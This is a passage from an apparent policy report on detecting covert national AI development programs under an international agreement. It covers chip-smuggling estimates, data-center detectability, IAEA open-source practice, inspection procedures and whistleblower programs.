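Another approach is to compare what the public evidence shows with an estimate of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) did this for the computing power of chips smuggled into China through 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the total was 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, the public evidence captured about 45 percent of the smuggled computing power, but across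 the interval that share ranges from less than a fifth to nearly all of it.

This is only a loose guide to recall for hidden programs, because it measures chips rather than projects. A reporter who traces a smuggled shipment may never learn what the buyer did with it. Prosecutors can also seize documents, which analysts working with tenders can't.

### A trial with nuclear trade records

The closest thing to a real test comes from nuclear trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, worked for two years with C4ADS, the group that later traced restricted chips, to see whether machine learning could find illicit nuclear trade in publicly available information. The software prepared the data and analyzed networks of companies that traded with one another, and analysts reviewed the leads.

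According to NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, the software produced 50 new leads from more than four million records. Automated preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours and help them identify twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work did. The project had identified at least ten entities that the US government added to an export control list during the study.

The ten listings are valuable because they are a form of outside confirmation, which searches for hidden AI programs almost entirely lack. But we can't calculate the software's precision from them. NTI credits the listings to the project's methods in general and does not say that all ten came from the 50 leads, so the precision is not necessarily 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. NTI's summary also does not give the number of leads that turned out to be innocent, or the number of traffickers in the data that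 the software missed.

The listings may not be fully independent confirmation either. Officials could have acted because of the project's research or already been investigating the same companies. A listing also reflects a government's judgment of risk, which is a lower standard than proof of smuggling.

NTI's count of successful leads leaves out the traffickers that nobody found, so it does not support NTI's suggestion that it may one day be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection.

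In a better test, researchers would give the software only records from before a certain date, have it rank companies by risk, and count how many of the companies the government later listed were near the top. They could do the same for chip smuggling, where indictments and Entity List additions supply some known cases. The data for such a test may be obtainable, since C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) offers its underlying records on request. A good result would show that the software could find chip smugglers. It would be much weaker evidence that the software could find secret frontier programs, which might use legally bought or domestic chips.

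### How large a project could stay hidden?

Without test results, researchers have used physical evidence and sales figures to estimate how large a secret project could be. Most of these estimates concern chips and data centers. None gives the probability that papers, job postings and tenders alone would expose a hidden program.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is deliberately concealing them. Such a facility uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building that size. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power use, and from that its computing capacity.

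Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower. If every 10,000-chip data center had one, finding a tower at a building of that size would multiply the odds that it is such a data center by about 33. But at that rate, a country with a million buildings of that size would have 30,000 with towers. Analysts can narrow these down because data center cooling towers tend to stand in tall arrays on the ground, while many ordinary ones are small rooftop units.

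Smaller facilities are harder to find for two reasons. Their equipment looks more ordinary, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. There are also many more places to check, which lowers the base rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

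The 10-megawatt limit relies on a single test of an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Because the test included only four smaller facilities, the classifier's true success rate on them could be as high as 60 percent. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public research.

These estimates become much more pessimistic if a program is deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide. For a rough upper limit, they subtract the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI has traced to an owning company from the 20.2 million chips, which leaves 4.5 million. They think further work could trace much of that remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This is a very loose limit on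 any one project, because many of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has listed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more specific estimate for Plan A, its proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI. The estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval assumes that China acts competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

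If those percentages applied to the current stock of 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 to 280,000 would be hidden. Even the lower figure is nearly ten times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the hidden share as 1.5 percent and reports the group's calculation that a project of that size would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous. The calculation depends on how fast such a project could improve its methods, which is much harder to estimate than the number of chips.

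The requirement of "unambiguous evidence" is also strict. The United States might have several alerts that together put the probability of a hidden program at 60 or 70 percent, and the project would still count as hidden under this definition.

The estimate also assumes far more access than outside analysts have. Under the plan, the two governments would trace chips through manufacturers' and sellers' records, and inspectors would visit the data centers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's case for verification is that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing is in large data centers that countries could declare.

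Other researchers are reluctant to give a number. Scher considers secret AI research harder to detect than past programs to build weapons of mass destruction, because its physical footprint is so small. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of national intelligence unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to train a model across many smaller sites. Ten facilities of 1,000 chips could then do much of the work of one facility of 10,000, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

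Public records do not easily fill that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they also leave fewer documents.

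## What part could this monitoring play in an international agreement?

Public records would probably be more useful under an agreement than they are today, because somebody could follow up an unusual tender or job posting with a question and then a visit. They would still be a minor source. The IAEA uses open-source information mainly to check what states have already told it, and the main proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely much more on tracking chips, informants and inspectors.

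### How the IAEA uses open sources

The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* lists three sources of information: the state's own reports, the agency's inspections and other safeguards work, and everything else, including open sources. The third source supplies a small share of the information. States were sending about 14,600 nuclear accounting reports a year, with around 700,000 entries, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

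Collection is largely automatic. As Krawec explains, the agency's Open Source Information System searches the web for nuclear keywords and twice a day adds new material, including news, journal articles and company announcements. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and an AI model ranks it by likely relevance. Each analyst confirms or discards the items for a set of countries, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

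The IAEA then looks for mismatches between open sources and the state's declaration. For example, a state might report no depleted uranium while the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centers lists a hospital machine that may contain some as shielding. Somebody then has to explain the difference. Open sources matter most for things that inspectors cannot weigh or count. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) gives research without nuclear material, equipment manufacturing and plans for future facilities as examples.

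Before acting on an article, analysts judge whether the source is credible, the technical details make sense and the work is relevant to safeguards. If a concern remains, the IAEA may write to the state, carry out an inspection or use complementary access, a visit under an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. When a tip comes from another government, the agency always approaches the accused state first. The agency says it can resolve most such cases.

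At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detecting diverted material, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities elsewhere in a country, it describes the necessary effort only in general terms, so even this long-established system has no target for its chance of finding a secret program.

### Which steps carry over to AI?

An AI agreement could easily adopt the IAEA's method of collecting public information. Krawec proposes a public database of AI information on this model and rates it highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Following up on the information is harder, because states do not declare their AI programs, governments can ignore researchers' letters, and no inspector has a right to enter a suspected laboratory.

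Voluntary disclosure could replace a small part of the missing declaration. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding summaries of computing use, which an analyst could compare with the company's known purchases. But the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme brought in only about 150 reports a year, roughly one for every hundred required accounting reports. That comparison is rough because the voluntary scheme covers fewer subjects. People running a secret program would have even less reason to volunteer information.

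Suppliers' records are a better substitute. When a state has little nuclear material to report, the IAEA also uses other states' reports of their exports to that state. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records could show much of what a country had received even if it declared nothing. The records would miss chips that smugglers later moved elsewhere, and a state could omit its own manufacturers' sales.

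An agreement would also make small purchases more informative. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The contracts at Northwestern Polytechnical University covered 18 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, and at least 40 older chips with roughly a third of that speed:

18 + (40 × 0.32) ≈ 31 H100-equivalents

These chips would exceed the limit if they were together in one unmonitored building. The university rented most of them, so the supplier may have kept those in its own data center. Under the agreement, an inspector could ask where the chips were.

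### What the proposals ask for

| Proposal | Measures aimed at people | Role of open-source information |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews at AI developers | Not one of the ten methods |
| Scher and Thiergart | Whistleblowers, interviews, tracking of experts | Signs that a country is profiting from AI |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | One of 15 supplementary mechanisms |
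| Scher and colleagues (draft agreement) | Interviews, employment monitoring, resident auditors | Help in locating chips |
| Scher (catalog of 28 mechanisms) | Whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations | Finding violators who are not hiding |

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs, interviews and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. The rating reflects how quickly governments could set them up, given a political push like the American response to the September 11 attacks, not how many violators they would catch.

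A careful violator can evade open-source monitoring, but Baker and colleagues see some value in it because evasion can leave other traces. A state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites may need to hire one of the few companies that have done such work, and somebody there may talk. An institute that stops advertising its orders may need a middleman, who would know about them.

Article IX, which has the draft agreement's most specific provisions on careers, would let the United States and China interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments would have to help, so monitors would not depend on LinkedIn profiles or the affiliations on papers. But the danger of profiling would be greater, because someone misidentified could face an official interview.

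Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The center offered scientists jobs as well as monitoring where they went. Similar job offers would be useful if an agreement put many AI researchers out of work.

Article VIII bars anyone from publishing prohibited research, which complicates the use of papers for monitoring. A paper on a banned training method would be evidence of a violation. But researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on the subject, so a gap like the one Flyorov noticed would be a normal result of compliance.

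Papers would then mainly expose people who break the rules openly, the group Scher has in mind. Scher has more confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect covert projects.

### From an alert to an inspection

Suppose the draft agreement is in force and a ship-design institute is not on any list of declared AI developers. Analysts notice that, within four months, the institute has advertised for engineers who have trained models on thousands of chips, two well-known AI researchers have named it as their employer, and it has ordered many high-speed network switches.

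| Step | Evidence needed to take it | Evidence that could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Original documents, confirmed names, a mismatch with a declaration | An explanation that others can check |
| Interview | A correctly identified person with a link to the work | Consistent accounts from several people |
| Inspection | Credible information about a particular site | Chip counts, serial numbers, power use, computer logs |

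Under Article XI of the draft, the other government must acknowledge a query within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A query needs only modest evidence, but it should be specific, because a government can easily deny that it is "building advanced AI". Inspectors can check the answer to a query about which chips the switches connect and where those chips are registered. The institute might reply that it simulates the flow of water around hulls and needs the switches to link ordinary processors.

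That reply would not explain the job postings, so the next step might be to interview the two researchers. Their home state could have an official present to protect them from misconduct, but few people would admit to working on a secret state project in front of their own government. Baker and colleagues think interviews could still expose a violation through inconsistencies, since a group may find it hard to lie convincingly. The interviewers could compare the answers with the job postings and the equipment order.

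The draft's interview clause mentions only researchers. A purchasing manager may know more about the switches, so negotiators should add support staff to it.

Article X requires credible information and a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council for an inspection. The host country must then grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the building's power use with what those chips should need. Scher adds that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so inspectors might also find these records.

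The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the United States and China would be the council's first members, and on a literal reading either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has yet requested one. A refusal would still be informative, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a failure to cooperate as a violation in itself.

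A query also gives a violator time to hide evidence. If the government takes the full five days to answer and another 24 hours to open the site, the institute has six days' warning, and outsiders watch the exits only on the last day. That is plenty of time to remove an eight-chip server, but hardly enough to move several thousand chips unnoticed. A country could request an inspection without sending a query first, but it might then use up an inspection on something the government would have explained in a letter.

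The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in each country. In the earlier example, software flagged 104 organizations, 4 of them correctly. If all 104 were in one country, queries and interviews would have to clear at least 84 of the 100 innocent ones for inspectors to be able to visit the rest within a year.

### How whistleblowers could help

An employee can explain what a project is for, which is usually unclear from a tender or job posting. Most whistleblower proposals are modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The company paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

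A government that had broken an AI agreement would be unlikely to pay a fine that could fund a reward for whistleblowers, so other countries would probably have to provide the money. Scher and colleagues worry that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country. Their draft agreement instead offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any confidentiality contract that would stop them from reporting a violation.

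A determined state could also block its employees' calls and messages to inspectors, so Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both suggest regular meetings in person. If inspectors met every employee, a meeting would not single out anyone who had something to report.

Public records and whistleblowers can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A reward may attract false reports, but inspectors can check a report against records the informant could hardly have invented, such as a tender published a year earlier. Inspectors could also use an unexplained purchase to decide which staff to interview.

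### Who should do the monitoring?

| | Access | Trust | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence agencies | Public records and secret sources | Low among rivals | Toward known adversaries |
| An international body | Public records, declarations, inspections | Higher, but open to dispute | Toward states and sites that report most |
| Independent researchers | Public records | Depends on whether others can check the work | Toward open countries and familiar languages |

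National intelligence agencies have the best access. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than through its own work. But the IAEA has also found some information from outside parties to lack credibility, and even a well-funded intelligence service badly misread Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes. Countries without strong agencies would have to rely on the United States and China to catch each other, which would do little to reassure those that distrust both.

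An international body could apply the same rules to everyone, though it would take longer to set up and would have no spies. It would still be accused of bias. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020) describes a dispute in which critics challenged the IAEA's objectivity over its practice of considering a country's nuclear activities as a whole. The IAEA promised to use the same six technical factors for every state, and it has teams and a review committee check each evaluation. An AI body would need similar rules for deciding whose careers to monitor.

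The draft agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China without filtering it, so a French or Indian company might reasonably hesitate to give it confidential records.

Independent researchers could start monitoring immediately, as Krawec argues, and anyone could check the documents they rely on. But Krawec is too optimistic in suggesting that a public database avoids access problems, since foreigners have already lost access to many Chinese records. Such a database might also show violators which traces attract attention. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate falsehoods could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific papers.

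The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. Independent researchers could collect and preserve public documents, and the international body could compare them with declarations and question governments. National agencies could supply tips, which the body would have to confirm before acting on them.

### Would monitoring destroy its own source?

A buyer whose tender leads to sanctions or an inspection has a reason not to publish the next one, as the earlier restrictions in China and Russia suggest. Cautious governments could then publish less while careless ones kept appearing in the alerts, which would be worse than a simple loss of data.

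The nuclear experience is more encouraging. Twelve years after the IAEA strengthened its use of open sources, Barletta and colleagues described an overwhelming and growing amount of information, with analysts reviewing hundreds of items a day. One likely reason is that most nuclear publications have nothing to do with weapons, so scientists have little to fear from publishing. It may also help that the agency asks governments questions before drawing conclusions. An AI body could do the same, but independent researchers usually publish their findings, so they may discourage openness more.

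An agreement could also require disclosure. Requiring organizations to publish research results could defeat the agreement's purpose, since publishing a better training method would help everyone else use it. Requiring them to register their research plans is safer. Scher's catalog includes a requirement for high-risk organizations to submit these plans to the authorities in advance, much as American researchers do for clinical trials. An organization that then did banned work would find it hard to claim it was an accident, unless the authorities had wrongly approved the plan.

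If an agreement required AI projects to be registered, leaving a secret project off the register would be a violation, and a paper or job posting could reveal the omission. Monitors could compare such evidence with the register, much as the IAEA compares its findings with states' declarations. The register would presumably be confidential, so independent researchers could not make the comparison themselves.

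Purchases are better suited to public disclosure, because a tender for a thousand chips reveals the size of the order but no training methods. An agreement could require governments to publish every chip purchase above a certain size and to answer queries if they close a procurement website. The draft already bans deliberate concealment from national technical means, which are a state's own methods of monitoring others, such as satellites. This ban probably does not cover a deleted tender, so negotiators would have to name such records explicitly.

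Armed forces would almost certainly demand exemptions from a duty to publish, and Chinese military buyers already classify many of their requests. Such a duty might therefore preserve records of ordinary government purchases but not of the military orders that monitors would most want to see.
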